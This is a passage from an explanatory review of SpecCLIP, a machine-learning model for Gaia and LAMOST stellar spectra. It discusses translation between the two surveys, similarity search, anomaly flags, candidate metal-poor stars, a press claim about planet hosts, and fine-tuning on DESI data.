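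Comparisons within a column are safer. From Gaia to LAMOST, the errors of the three versions differ by about 0.1 per cent, which makes no practical difference. From LAMOST to Gaia, CLIP-split's error is 10 per cent higher than CLIP-pr's. Zhao and colleagues credit CLIP-pr's result to its having both reconstruction and prediction decoders, but CLIP-split also has both and did worst of the three. CLIP-split's larger error could instead be because its decoder for this direction is less than half the size of CLIP-pr's, or because that decoder uses only the 512 shared numbers.

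The comparison lacks a simple baseline. One would be to predict the average spectrum for every star. Another would be to find the most similar LAMOST spectrum in the training set and use that star's measured Gaia spectrum as the prediction. If the second method did as well as the decoder, the decoder would be more convenient but no more accurate.

Alignment worked, raising the average similarity score for true pairs from 0.053 to about 0.78. The corresponding angle between the two embeddings fell from about 87 degrees, almost a right angle, to 39 degrees.

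Small differences in similarity between the versions mean little. CLIP-split has the highest similarity, but Zhao and colleagues point out that shorter embeddings tend to have higher similarities, and CLIP-pr reached a lower contrastive loss in training. The paper doesn't report how often a star's own spectrum from the other survey ranks first or among the first ten, which would be more useful for judging a search.

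### What a translated spectrum contains

A translated spectrum is a prediction based on stars that look alike in the first survey, not a new measurement of the star. In an April 2026 talk, *Decoding the Chemical Fossil Record*, Zhao described the step from Gaia to LAMOST as a prediction made through "shared physical information". Anything outside that shared information has to come from the training stars.

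Suppose two giants have the same temperature, gravity and iron abundance but different amounts of magnesium. In LAMOST spectra, a magnesium line near 517 nm reaches down to 0.60 in star A and 0.80 in star B. The line is about 0.3 nm wide at LAMOST's resolution. If Gaia's prisms spread the same missing light over 10 nm, the line becomes about thirty times shallower:

star A: 0.40 × 0.3/10 = 0.012  
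star B: 0.20 × 0.3/10 = 0.006

The two XP spectra therefore differ by only 0.6 per cent of the star's light at that wavelength. About a third of the 13 million red giants that *JEPA for astronomy* selected from Gaia had noise above 1.6 per cent at a typical point. The Gaia encoder can hardly tell the two stars apart by this line, so it gives them nearly the same embedding. If the line typically reaches 0.70 in such giants, the decoder will predict about 0.70 for both. The predicted line is too shallow for A and too deep for B, although both predicted spectra look sharp and clean.

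The model may recover part of the difference if magnesium affects other parts of the XP spectrum, or if stars with more magnesium also tend to differ in some other visible way. But no decoder can add information about this particular star. If m is the star's magnesium abundance, x its Gaia spectrum and ŷ the LAMOST spectrum that the program calculates from x, then

I(m; ŷ) ≤ I(m; x)

where I is mutual information. Zhao and Ting (2026), in *Foundation Models for Astrophysics*, make the same point in general terms: a representation can make information easier to use but "cannot conjure information the observation never held".

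If SpecCLIP estimates a very low iron abundance from a Gaia spectrum, the translated LAMOST spectrum will probably show weak iron lines as well. This agreement would not independently confirm the estimate, because both results come from the same Gaia data. Confirming the star's composition requires an observed spectrum with finer detail.

### Why some translations fail

Zhao and colleagues report that translation works well in both directions for most test stars. Predictions are poor for some stars, especially from LAMOST to Gaia. The researchers suggest dust, unresolved binaries and other unusual objects as possible causes.

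Dust is a problem because normalisation removes nearly all direct evidence of it from the LAMOST spectrum. For example, one of two identical stars might lie behind dust that blocks 30 per cent of the light at 550 nm and 20 per cent at 800 nm. If the clear star's Gaia value at 800 nm is 0.80, the dusty star's is 0.80 × 0.80/0.70, or 0.91. Their normalised LAMOST spectra are almost the same, so the decoder has only indirect clues to the dust and might predict 0.85 for both.

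An unresolved binary is a pair of stars so close together on the sky that the telescope records them as one. Suppose a star like the Sun has a companion at 4,000 kelvin with 0.62 times its radius. If both radiate as blackbodies, the companion adds about 4 per cent to the light at 480 nm, in the middle of SpecCLIP's LAMOST range, and 11 per cent at 900 nm. The LAMOST spectrum looks nearly like that of the Sun-like star alone, so the decoder predicts a Gaia spectrum for a single star. In the measured Gaia spectrum, the light at 900 nm relative to 550 nm is about 5 per cent higher than it would be for the Sun-like star alone.

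A little extra dust would also raise that value by 5 per cent. If the Gaia score corresponds to a typical error of 6 per cent, many binaries of this kind would be hard to distinguish from ordinary prediction errors. Nearly half of Sun-like stars have a companion, so the training pairs must include many binaries, and the decoder's predictions may already include some of the companions' red light.

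Translation from Gaia to LAMOST has a different weakness, which affects fast-moving stars. If a star is moving at 300 km/s relative to the Sun, its magnesium lines are shifted by about 0.5 nm. LAMOST can detect this shift, but Gaia's XP spectra can't show it. The decoder would therefore put the lines in the wrong places, causing a large error even if the star were otherwise ordinary. Many old stars in the Milky Way's outer halo move this fast.

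### Searching for similar stars

To search for similar stars, the program computes the embedding of a chosen spectrum, the query, and lists the spectra in a database whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to it. Zhao and colleagues did this with CLIP-pr on 82,057 spectra, leaving the query out of the database. In the two examples they show, the spectra found within each survey and across surveys closely resemble the query or its counterpart.

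Comparing one query with 82,057 embeddings takes about 63 million multiplications, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. Searching the full set of about 220 million Gaia spectra would take 170 billion multiplications, and storing the embeddings at four bytes per number would take about 680 gigabytes. For archives of more than about 100,000 spectra, *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026), a paper on a classifier for supernovae and other short-lived events, recommends a standard approximate index, which avoids comparing the query with every entry.

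Suppose an astronomer has the LAMOST spectrum of a rare star and wants Gaia spectra of others like it. Zhao and colleagues describe several ways to do this:

- Compare the LAMOST embedding directly with the Gaia embeddings.
- Find the most similar LAMOST spectra, then look up the same stars' Gaia spectra in a cross-match table, which lists the stars that both surveys have observed.
- If the rare star's own Gaia spectrum is available, search the Gaia embeddings with that instead.
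- Use the star's Gaia spectrum to find similar LAMOST spectra, then look up their Gaia counterparts.

Searching within LAMOST makes the best use of its fine detail, but the cross-match table limits the results to stars that LAMOST has observed. The table used for SpecCLIP's training pairs covers about 0.4 per cent of the stars with published XP spectra. The astronomer has to search Gaia's embeddings to find candidates among the rest. Most of the bright stars in LAMOST also have an XP spectrum, so the third method will often be possible, and it avoids any remaining mismatch between the surveys.

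That mismatch can cause problems when a search mixes both surveys. According to *JEPA for astronomy*, contrastive training tends to leave each survey's embeddings in a separate region of the shared space, a separation called a modality gap. A star's Gaia spectrum might then have a similarity of 0.95 to another star's Gaia spectrum but only 0.78 to the same star's LAMOST spectrum. Ranking the results from each survey separately is safer.

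Astronomers also can't choose which kind of similarity the search uses. An XP embedding still contains information about dust, as *JEPA for astronomy* notes, so a star with the same composition as the query star but much less dust may rank below a different type of star with the same reddening. For a property with reliable labels, such as iron abundance, selecting stars by their estimated values is more direct. Search is more useful for a rare type of star with too few known examples to train a network.

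*Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* shows how to measure the quality of a search by using the results to classify spectra. The 15 nearest embeddings by cosine distance gave the correct class for 86.8 per cent of test spectra, about the same as the full classifier's 86.6 per cent. That model was trained on class labels, which makes the task easier. SpecCLIP's existing labels would allow a similar test, but its paper judges the search only by how similar the spectra look.

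### Flagging unusual stars by translation error

Zhao and colleagues propose using failed translations to find unusual objects. If SpecCLIP predicts most Gaia spectra well from LAMOST data, a large error could point to a binary, for example. They leave a systematic test to future work. The Chinese Academy of Sciences nevertheless says the model can "even help identify peculiar celestial objects".

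Related methods suggest the idea is reasonable. Suzuki (2026), in *Autoencoder-based framework for anomaly detection in stellar spectra*, trained a network to compress and rebuild spectra from the MaNGA Stellar Library, then looked for those it rebuilt badly. The flagged objects included two carbon stars, whose atmospheres contain more carbon than oxygen, and a giant star late in its life. Another flagged spectrum probably resulted from a fault in the instrument or the data processing. *A Wavelength-Aware Unsupervised Learning Approach for Large, Multicolor, Photometric Surveys* (2025) applied a similar comparison to brightness in five colour bands. It picked out a double star with strongly contrasting colours and a star in front of a galaxy. Neither had looked unusual before it was compared with its rebuilt version.

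Unlike these methods, translation error compares two separate observations, so it can reveal a mismatch between a star's blue lines and its red light even if each spectrum looks normal by itself. But it can miss an unusual star if the two spectra are consistent with each other, or if the unusual feature is too fine for Gaia to record. Bad calibration, light from a neighbouring star or an incorrect cross-match could also produce a large error for an ordinary star. Zhao and Ting treat an anomaly flag as a first step in sorting candidates, since observing conditions alone can make a star look unusual.

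SpecCLIP's decoders also give a single value at each wavelength, with no uncertainty. One way to allow for this would be to score each star by

A = (1/n) Σₖ (xₖ − x̂ₖ)² / (σₖ² + sₖ²)

where n is the number of points, xₖ the measured value at point k, x̂ₖ the predicted one, σₖ the measurement error and sₖ the typical translation error for ordinary stars of the same kind. Suppose the prediction is off by 0.05 everywhere and the measurement error is 0.01. If translations are normally accurate to 0.01, A is 12.5 and the star is clearly unusual. If they are normally accurate only to 0.05, A is about 1 and the star is unremarkable.

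The paper doesn't report what share of unusual stars the method finds (the detection rate) or what share of ordinary stars it flags by mistake (the false-alarm rate). For rare objects, the false-alarm rate matters most. In a sample of a million stars that includes 100 of a rare type, a method that flags 90 per cent of the rare stars and only 1 per cent of the others would produce 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged stars would then be worth observing further.

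*StarEmbed* (2025), a benchmark for models of variable stars, includes a test of this kind. The test mixes stars of ten rare types, all absent from the training set, with ordinary variable stars. A program then ranks all the stars by how unusual their embeddings are, and the score is the share of top-ranked stars that belong to the rare types.

Later work by members of the SpecCLIP team does not report such figures. The February 2026 follow-up by Zhao and colleagues mainly tests estimates of stellar properties for DESI, and *JEPA for astronomy* examines how easily simple models can recover those properties from embeddings. In the April talk, Zhao showed a translated spectrum and named anomaly detection as a benefit, but gave no detection rates. Known binaries and carbon stars observed by both surveys would make a suitable test set, and the weights Zhao and colleagues released already support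 translation in both directions.

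## Looking for the Milky Way's oldest stars and for planet hosts

Astronomers can use SpecCLIP's iron estimates to search Gaia's spectra for some of the oldest stars in the Milky Way. Zhao and colleagues have published a map of 135,370 candidates but have not yet published any confirmed ones. According to a press report, the model has also helped in a search for Earth-like planets.

### Why stars with little iron are probably old

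The first stars formed from almost pure hydrogen and helium. Many were probably massive and exploded within a few million years, releasing the first iron into the surrounding gas.

It takes very little iron to reach [Fe/H] = −3. Iron makes up about 0.13 per cent of the Sun's mass, so gas at −3 is only about 1.3 millionths iron. A typical explosion of a massive star releases roughly 0.07 solar masses of iron. If all of it mixed with pure hydrogen and helium, it could enrich this much gas to −3:

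0.07 / 0.0000013 ≈ 54,000 solar masses

Bringing the same gas to −1 would take a hundred such explosions. A star below −3 may therefore contain material from only one or a few earlier stars. *Mapping the Milky Way with Gaia Bp/Rp spectra I* (2024) notes that these stars may have formed from gas enriched only by the first stars.

Stars with less than about 0.8 times the Sun's mass live longer than the age of the universe, so some from this early period still exist. The relative amounts of carbon, magnesium and other elements in them give clues to how massive the first stars were and how they exploded. Their orbits show where in the young Galaxy they formed, or whether they came from a smaller galaxy that the Milky Way absorbed. But a star's low iron content doesn't give its age in years, and stars from small galaxies can be younger than their iron content suggests.

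### The candidates and the "metal-poor heart"

Zhao and colleagues used the Gaia half of CLIP-pr to find stars with an estimated [Fe/H] between −5 and −3. On their map, the candidates are concentrated towards the Galactic centre. The team compares this concentration with the "metal-poor heart" of the Galaxy, which Rix and colleagues (2022) described in *The Poor Old Heart of the Milky Way*.

Rix and colleagues also used Gaia XP spectra to look for metal-poor stars within about 5 kiloparsecs (16,000 light years) of the Milky Way's centre. They measured [M/H], which is like [Fe/H] but covers all elements heavier than helium. They found about 70,000 stars below −1, 20,000 below −1.5 and just over 4,000 below −2, with the most metal-poor at about −2.5. Most of the stars had measured velocities, so the team could calculate their orbits. Nearly all the stars that stay close to the centre had compositions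 suggesting they formed in the proto-Galaxy, the earliest part of the Milky Way.

Zhao and colleagues say their candidates extend this population to much lower iron abundances. That is plausible, partly because the earlier method may have caused the limit of −2.5. *The Extremely Metal Rich Knot of Stars* (2024) reports that XP estimates for the most metal-poor stars tend to be too high. An older catalogue might therefore list a star at −2.6 when its true value is −3.2.

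The number of candidates is harder to explain. In the sample that Rix and colleagues studied, the count falls by a factor of about 17 between −1 and −2. If it fell by the same factor again, there would be only about 240 stars below −3. SpecCLIP's list isn't limited to the inner Galaxy, so it should be longer, but it has more than 500 times as many stars. This difference is a reason to check the list for errors, although the two samples are too different for it to prove that there are many.

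The concentration towards the centre doesn't show that the candidates are genuine, because most kinds of star are more numerous in that direction. *The Extremely Metal Rich Knot of Stars* found that giants with at least twice the Sun's metal content are also concentrated there. Ordinary stars with incorrect estimates would probably produce a similar map.

Zhao and colleagues don't describe any cuts for dust, temperature or spectrum quality when they present the list. Their iron labels also end at about −4, so any estimate between −5 and −4 is an extrapolation.

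The balanced training sample may also push uncertain estimates too low, because it has a larger share of metal-poor stars than the survey. Suppose a blurred spectrum fits [Fe/H] = −2.5 and −3.5 equally well. If the two kinds of star are equally common in training, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is −3.0. If stars at −2.5 are really ten times as common, the best estimate is about −2.6. Balancing helps the model find rare stars but can also add false candidates.

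### How small errors fill a list of rare stars

The following example is an illustration, not an estimate for SpecCLIP's list. Suppose that stars become ten times rarer with each step of 1 dex towards lower iron, and that measurement errors follow a normal distribution with a spread of σ. There are many more stars just above −3 than just below it, so more stars cross the limit by mistake in the downward direction than in the upward direction. The share of stars measured below −3 that really are below it is

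purity = Φ(−a) + ½ exp(−a²/2), where a = σ ln 10

Here Φ(−*a*) is the probability that a normally distributed value is more than *a* standard deviations below its mean. The table shows the outcomes for every 1,000 stars that are truly below −3.

| | σ = 0.18 dex | σ = 0.36 dex |
|---|---|---|
| Stars measured below −3 | 1,090 | 1,410 |
| Genuine stars among them | 870 | 790 |
| False candidates | 220 | 620 |
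| Genuine stars missed | 130 | 210 |
| Purity | 80% | 56% |

Zhao and colleagues give 0.18 dex as the upper limit on the scatter between their Gaia estimates below −2 and other catalogues. Doubling the scatter nearly triples the number of false candidates. Purity also depends on how quickly the stars become rarer. If they become 17 times rarer per dex, as in the inner Galaxy sample, purity at σ = 0.18 falls from 80 to about 74 per cent.

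Most of the false candidates in this example would still be interesting. A star measured at −3.0 with an error of 0.18 dex has a true value of about −2.9 on average, so it is still very metal-poor.

Rare, large errors can do more damage because they add ordinary stars to the list. Zhao and colleagues calculated the scatter they report after discarding the largest differences, so it can't rule out such errors.

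Even a tiny rate of large errors could matter in a catalogue as big as Gaia's. Huang's undated slides, *Synergy between SPHEREx and LAMOST*, list a SpecCLIP catalogue of more than 200 million stars with XP spectra. If the 135,370 candidates came from a search of that size, they make up about one star in 1,500. If the model gave one ordinary star in 3,000 a false estimate below −3, it would add about 67,000 false candidates, half the list. A comparison with 30,000 ordinary stars from another survey would contain only about ten such errors, and the calculation of σ would discard them.

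### A check of candidates from another catalogue

High-resolution spectra can confirm whether a candidate is genuine, because they show individual iron lines that Gaia's prisms blur together. In *Evaluating classifications of extremely metal-poor candidates selected from Gaia XP spectra*, Thai, Casey and colleagues (2026) used such spectra to check a catalogue that Andrae, Chandra and Rix published in 2023. The catalogue gives metallicities for more than 175 million stars, estimated with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. The study didn't test SpecCLIP or its list of candidates.

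Thai and colleagues chose bright red giants with a catalogue metallicity below −2.5, so most weren't predicted to be extremely metal-poor. They observed 90 of them in early 2024 with a spectrograph in Chile that has a resolving power of 48,000, more than 25 times LAMOST's. Fifteen were hot stars of types O, B or A. The other 75 all had metallicities below −2, and 13 were at or below −3, with the lowest at −3.43. Twenty-two of the 75 were new discoveries, including two of those 13.

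For the 75 metal-poor stars, the catalogue agreed well with the new measurements down to a metallicity of about −3. Its errors were more often overestimates than underestimates. This supports the idea that XP spectra, though coarse, contain enough information to find very metal-poor stars.

All 15 hot stars were within 10 degrees of the Galactic plane, where most of the dust lies. Only six of the 21 candidates in that region (29 per cent) were metal-poor, compared with all 69 candidates outside it.

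A hot star behind dust can look like a metal-poor giant. Its atmosphere is too hot to produce most of the metal lines seen in cooler stars, and the dust gives it the colour of a cooler star. A program that misclassifies it as a cool giant can then assign it a very low metallicity to match the missing lines. If the star has the Sun's composition but the catalogue lists its metallicity as −2.6, the error is 2.6 dex, more than 14 times a σ of 0.18.

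Two other XP catalogues avoided this error. Thai and colleagues found that none of the 15 hot stars appeared among the metal-poor candidates in a catalogue by Yao and colleagues, who had corrected the spectra for dust. A catalogue by Khalatyan and colleagues, which included hotter stars in its training data, also gave reasonable values for all 15. But it overestimated the metallicity of genuine metal-poor stars by as much as 2 dex.

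Strict cuts can also remove genuine metal-poor stars. The red-giant sample in the Andrae catalogue excludes stars with uncertain distances, including one with [Fe/H] below −4 that other astronomers later discovered. Avoiding the Galactic plane would miss others. Thai and colleagues mention 12 extremely metal-poor stars near the plane that the catalogue had listed as more metal-rich than they are.

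The detailed spectra also revealed differences that an iron estimate can't show. For example, two very metal-poor stars probably have different histories. One has nearly eight times the Sun's ratio of magnesium to iron and a high carbon abundance. The other has unusually little magnesium, and its composition and orbit suggest that it came from a very faint dwarf galaxy.

### Why candidates near the Galactic centre need their own test

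SpecCLIP's candidates are most concentrated towards the Galactic centre, which Thai and colleagues didn't observe. They chose targets with right ascensions, the sky's equivalent of longitude, between 70 and 200 degrees, while the centre is at about 266. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how well any XP catalogue works there.

Dust dims visible light from the Milky Way's centre by about 30 magnitudes, a factor of a trillion, so Gaia can't see ordinary stars there. The stars it detects in that direction are closer to us, or above or below the thickest dust. The amount of dust can also vary greatly between neighbouring lines of sight, which makes it hard to correct for. Even with high-resolution spectra, Thai and colleagues got implausible temperatures and gravities for 11 stars when they used the standard dust map. They corrected five using three-dimensional dust maps. Those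 maps didn't cover the other six, so the team estimated their gravities from theoretical models of old red giants.

SpecCLIP may handle dust better than the tested catalogue. Its Gaia embeddings contain enough information to estimate reddening well, and the team included hot stars in the LAMOST encoder's training data. But a separate small network estimates iron, and Zhao and colleagues don't say how many hot, dusty stars were in its training set. In a set of slides, Huang calls infrared observations "extremely important" for dusty regions such as the Galaxy's central bulge.

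Astronomers could check many of the candidates without taking new spectra. *The dawn is quiet II* (2025) compared several XP catalogues by how fast their stars orbit the Galaxy. Stars in the disc mostly orbit together at more than 200 km/s, while most genuinely metal-poor stars, as a group, rotate slowly around the Galaxy. The study found that disc stars mistaken for metal-poor ones become common at estimated metallicities above −2. A large group of fast-rotating stars below −3 in SpecCLIP's list would suggest contamination, although a few genuine metal-poor stars have disc-like orbits.

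The same study also used brightness and colour. The slow-rotating stars matched the pattern expected for a population 13 billion years old, while stars that didn't fit often rotated with the disc. Applying both tests to SpecCLIP's candidates would help show whether the concentration near the centre consists of old stars. Velocities exist only for the brighter candidates, so the faint ones would need new spectra.

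Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a follow-up study of their candidates was under way, but no results from it appear to have been published as of early December 2026. A September 2026 paper, *High Resolution Spectroscopic Follow-up Observation Results for 13 EMP Candidates*, covers a similar subject but took its targets from a different catalogue, based on brightness in the SkyMapper survey's colour filters. Its selection criteria were stricter than any Zhao and colleagues describe for their list. Stars needed an estimated [Fe/H] below −3 with an uncertainty under 0.3 dex, and were excluded if their Gaia positions suggested an unresolved companion.

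### The planet-host claim

The Chinese Academy of Sciences text says that SpecCLIP "has accurately characterized the features of planet-hosting stars" in a mission searching for Earth-like planets, and that this made screening for potentially habitable planets more efficient. The text doesn't name the mission, the number of stars analysed or the properties measured, and it gives no figures for accuracy or efficiency. No published paper appears to describe the work, and the tests in the SpecCLIP paper don't include planet hosts as a sample.

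Better measurements of stars can certainly help in such a search. When a planet passes in front of its star, it blocks a fraction of the light:

depth = (planet's radius / star's radius)²

For the Earth and the Sun, the depth is about 0.008 per cent. It gives only the ratio of the two radii, so if the estimate of the star's radius is 5 per cent too large, the planet's will be too.

Astronomers can calculate a star's radius from its total light output L and temperature T, since the radius is proportional to √L/T². For a star like the Sun, an error of 130 kelvin, about SpecCLIP's scatter for LAMOST temperatures, changes the calculated radius by roughly 4.5 per cent if L is known. If dust blocks 10 per cent more light than astronomers assume, they will underestimate L by 10 per cent and the radius by about 5 per cent. L also determines how far from the star a planet could have a temperature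 like Earth's.

SpecCLIP can also estimate a star's radius directly, but the published test shows little about how accurate it is for planet hosts. The typical error was about 0.7 solar radii in a sample of mostly red giants, which are many times larger than the Sun. That error would be far too large for a Sun-like star, and Zhao and colleagues don't give a separate figure for dwarfs.

One of Huang's slides about SpecCLIP may be a clue to the mission. Its heading is "ET area reddening", and ET is a common abbreviation for Earth 2.0, a proposed Chinese space telescope. Earth 2.0's goals include further observations of the area where the Kepler telescope searched for planets, according to *The PLATO field selection process. II. Characterization of LOPS2* (2025). If ET means Earth 2.0 here, SpecCLIP may have helped measure dust in the telescope's target area. That would be useful for choosing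 stars, but it is a narrower task than characterising planet hosts.

A more complete description exists for the European Space Agency's PLATO mission, which will also look for Earth-like planets around Sun-like stars. *The PLATO Input Catalogue of targets (tPIC)* (2026) lists 217,741 stars for the mission's first long observation, including 789 known planet hosts. The stars were selected using Gaia's measurements of position and brightness, along with three-dimensional maps of interstellar dust. A comparable description for SpecCLIP would need to identify the stars it analysed and show how much its estimates improved on those already available from Gaia.

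## Applying the model to a survey it was not trained on

New surveys often have millions of spectra but few stars with reliable labels, so it would help if a model trained on one telescope's spectra also worked on another's. In February 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested whether SpecCLIP's embeddings make it easier to transfer a model from LAMOST to DESI, a survey SpecCLIP was not trained on. Zhao, Ting and Huang co-wrote both this study and the SpecCLIP paper, so the test isn't independent, but its results were still mixed. A small network that works directly on the spectra did about as well as the embeddings overall, and better for some stars.

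DESI, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, is on a 4-metre telescope at Kitt Peak in Arizona. It mainly maps galaxies, but observes stars when the sky is too bright for that. Its first data release covers more than 4 million stars, according to Koposov, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DESI Data Release 1*. The spectra run from 360 to 980 nm, and their resolving power rises from about 2,000 at the blue end to 5,000 at the red end.

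### How the test worked

Zhao and colleagues interpolated the DESI spectra to the 1,462 wavelengths that SpecCLIP uses for LAMOST and divided out the continuum in the same way. They don't mention blurring the spectra to LAMOST's resolution. Near the magnesium lines at 517 nm, DESI's resolving power is about 3,000 and LAMOST's is 1,800, so the same narrow line can look up to 1.7 times as deep in a DESI spectrum as in a LAMOST one.

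The researchers compared four inputs to an MLP: the normalised spectrum, and embeddings from the LAMOST encoder alone, from plain contrastive alignment (CLIP) and from CLIP-split. They first trained each MLP on labelled LAMOST stars, using 90,106 for [Fe/H] and 85,400 for [α/Fe]. With the spectrum as input, the MLP has about 2.06 million weights, a twentieth as many as SpecCLIP's LAMOST encoder.

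DESI and APOGEE have 8,104 suitable stars in common, and the team used APOGEE's values as labels. They set aside 2,069 of these stars for fine-tuning and 5,539 for testing. They ran each unchanged MLP on the test stars first, which is the zero-shot test, and then ran it after fine-tuning. The encoders stayed fixed throughout.

The table gives R² for [Fe/H], averaged over five runs. "Metal-poor" means [Fe/H] below −1. The fine-tuned results use a residual head, a small correcting network.

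| Input | Zero-shot: all | Metal-rich | Metal-poor | Fine-tuned: all | Metal-rich | Metal-poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | 0.873 | 0.833 | 0.678 | 0.923 | 0.904 | 0.636 |
| Encoder | 0.833 | 0.779 | 0.694 | 0.922 | 0.913 | 0.196 |
| CLIP | 0.851 | 0.810 | 0.465 | 0.922 | 0.918 | 0.003 |
| CLIP-split | 0.839 | 0.791 | 0.537 | 0.933 | 0.927 | 0.219 |

Without fine-tuning, the plain spectrum gave the best overall result, though the network using it underestimated iron in metal-rich stars and slightly overestimated it in metal-poor ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to differences in resolution and noise. Resolution alone probably doesn't explain the underestimate in metal-rich stars, because higher resolution makes spectral lines deeper, which should make a star look richer in iron.

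After fine-tuning, CLIP-split did best overall, with a root-mean-square error about 7 per cent lower than the plain network's, but its squared errors for metal-poor stars were more than twice as large. For [α/Fe], the plain spectrum gave the best result, with an R² of 0.829, compared with 0.810 for the best embedding.

### The 79 metal-poor test stars

Only 79 of the 5,539 test stars have [Fe/H] below −1, so a few bad estimates can greatly change the R² for this group. If the true [Fe/H] values in the group have a standard deviation of 0.3 dex, a single error of 1 dex lowers R² by 0.14. Three such errors would account for the difference between 0.636 and 0.219.

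In his April 2026 talk, Zhao said the simple MLP performed best for metal-poor stars and suggested that training directly on spectra captures faint features better. The zero-shot results don't fit this explanation well. Before fine-tuning, the encoder's embeddings gave an R² of 0.694 for these stars, slightly better than the 0.678 from the spectrum. The embeddings therefore still contained the information, and the large gap appeared only during fine-tuning.

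How the team chose the stars may explain part of that gap. The fine-tuning set contains every suitable star hotter than 4,500 kelvin with [Fe/H] below −0.7, while the test set includes stars down to 4,000 kelvin. If both cuts used the same temperatures, all 79 metal-poor test stars are cooler than every star in the fine-tuning set. The poor results could then come from extrapolating to cool stars, for which APOGEE's labels are also less reliable.

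The test set would also contain no warm metal-poor stars, which DESI observes in large numbers. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Determining Stellar Elemental Abundances from DESI Spectra with the Data-Driven Payne*, found that most metal-poor stars in DESI's early data are dwarfs near the end of their hydrogen-burning life, which are warm. The 79 stars are therefore weak evidence of how well either method would work on the metal-poor stars that DESI users are most likely to study.

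### Three ways to fine-tune

Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of adapting an MLP to DESI.

A residual head leaves the original network f unchanged and trains a second, smaller network h beside it. The new estimate is

ŷ = f(x) + h(x)

where x is the spectrum or embedding. If f gives −0.30 for a star whose label is −0.20, training pushes h towards +0.10. With a spectrum as input, h has about 562,000 weights.

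Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes the calculation inside the network. It freezes each large table of weights W and adds the product of two thin tables:

W′ = W + sAB

where s is a fixed scale factor. The first layer has about 1.5 million weights, in a table of 1,462 by 1,024. Here A is 1,462 by 128 and B is 128 by 1,024, so training adjusts only about 318,000 numbers for this layer.

Full fine-tuning adjusts all 2.06 million weights. It is the most flexible method, but with few stars it can easily overwrite what the network learned from LAMOST.

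The next table compares the methods, with plain spectra as input. The last row is for a network trained only on the 2,069 DESI stars.

| Method | [Fe/H], all | [Fe/H], metal-rich | [Fe/H], metal-poor | [α/Fe], all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.873 | 0.833 | 0.678 | 0.776 |
| Residual head | 0.923 | 0.904 | 0.636 | 0.799 |
| LoRA | 0.922 | 0.904 | 0.571 | 0.829 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.923 | 0.911 | 0.329 | 0.816 |
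| DESI stars only | 0.880 | 0.878 | −0.736 | 0.761 |

The three methods perform almost equally well for iron overall, but the residual head degrades results the least for metal-poor stars. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the LAMOST training set already included a good selection of metal-poor stars, so the network's output needs only a small correction. LoRA and full fine-tuning change the network's internal features, and because nearly 90% of the fine-tuning stars are metal-rich, the changes mostly suit metal-rich stars.

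The researchers shifted the weights in random directions and measured the error for the 79 metal-poor stars. The lowest error they found was usually higher and farther from the starting weights with LoRA than with the residual head. This is consistent with LoRA overfitting to metal-rich stars, but a few random directions cover very little of the range of possible weights.

For [α/Fe], the researchers recommend LoRA. They suggest that the network needs deeper changes because this ratio combines several elements and is more sensitive to differences in resolution and noise. Its values are also spread more evenly, which reduces the risk of overfitting to one group. The explanation is reasonable, but the ranking of methods isn't stable. With 500 fine-tuning stars, the residual head reached 0.840 for [α/Fe], better than LoRA at any sample size.

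### How many new stars the method needs

Zhao and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with smaller samples and tested each version on the same 5,539 stars. The table gives the overall R².

| Labelled DESI stars | 0 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,069 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [Fe/H], spectrum, residual head | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.910 | 0.916 | 0.923 |
| [Fe/H], CLIP-split, residual head | 0.839 | 0.916 | 0.925 | 0.926 | 0.927 | 0.933 |
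| [Fe/H], spectrum, DESI stars only | – | −0.575 | 0.098 | 0.433 | 0.826 | 0.880 |
| [α/Fe], spectrum, LoRA | 0.776 | 0.808 | 0.827 | 0.820 | 0.828 | 0.829 |
| [α/Fe], spectrum, residual head | 0.776 | 0.830 | 0.813 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.799 |

The second row shows the strongest evidence for SpecCLIP. With 200 fine-tuning stars, CLIP-split did as well overall as the plain network did with 2,069. This could help an astronomer who has only a few hundred labels and studies mostly metal-rich stars. For metal-poor stars, however, the same 200-star version had an R² of −0.098, which is worse than guessing their average for every star.

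For the plain network, 100 stars were enough to correct the underestimated iron in metal-rich stars, and about 200 began to correct a similar bias in [α/Fe]. But small samples made the individual iron estimates noisier, and it took 1,000 to 2,000 stars for the typical error σ to match that of the unchanged network. R² improved with fewer stars because it also reflects systematic offsets, which σ largely leaves out.

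The results for networks trained only on DESI stars exaggerate the benefit of training on LAMOST first. These networks used the same learning rate as the fine-tuning runs, 0.00001, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. But a network that starts from random weights needs much larger changes. With 100 stars in batches of 32 and at most 200 passes through the data, it made no more than about 800 small adjustments. Zhao and colleagues found that a learning rate a hundred times higher gave better results for both properties with the full sample, although the network then overestimated iron in metal-poor stars.

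Another method may need even fewer labels. *Armillary* (2026) describes a method that places similar DESI spectra near each other on a map without using labels, then transfers APOGEE's values from labelled stars to their neighbours. A few dozen labelled stars were enough to estimate the three basic stellar parameters. Nobody appears to have compared this method with SpecCLIP on the same test stars.

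### Which spectral lines affect the iron estimate

For metal-poor stars, the plain networks' iron estimates depend most on hydrogen, then on magnesium and then on iron lines. Zhao and colleagues found this order with a saliency map, which gives the sensitivity at each wavelength:

S(λ) = |∂[Fe/H] / ∂F(λ)|

where F(λ) is the normalised brightness at wavelength λ. If S is 0.5 at some point, a change of 0.02 in brightness there shifts the estimated [Fe/H] by about 0.01 dex.

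The line at 518.4 nm mattered most of the three magnesium lines near 517 nm. The network already responded to the correct iron lines in DESI spectra before fine-tuning, and the residual head strengthened its response to most of them. This is good evidence that some of what the network learned from LAMOST concerns real spectral features and not just the instrument.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the network works through the elements in order, but the map doesn't show this or explain why a line matters. The maps also cover only networks that take the spectrum as input, so they don't show which lines affect estimates from SpecCLIP's embeddings.

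### Recovering the thin and thick disks

A model can be accurate for individual stars and still blur the patterns that astronomers want to study. Most stars near the Sun belong to the Milky Way's thin disk or thick disk. The thick disk formed its stars faster, so their [α/Fe] is about 0.2 dex higher than that of thin-disk stars with the same iron abundance. Good measurements therefore show two separate bands on a plot of [α/Fe] against [Fe/H].

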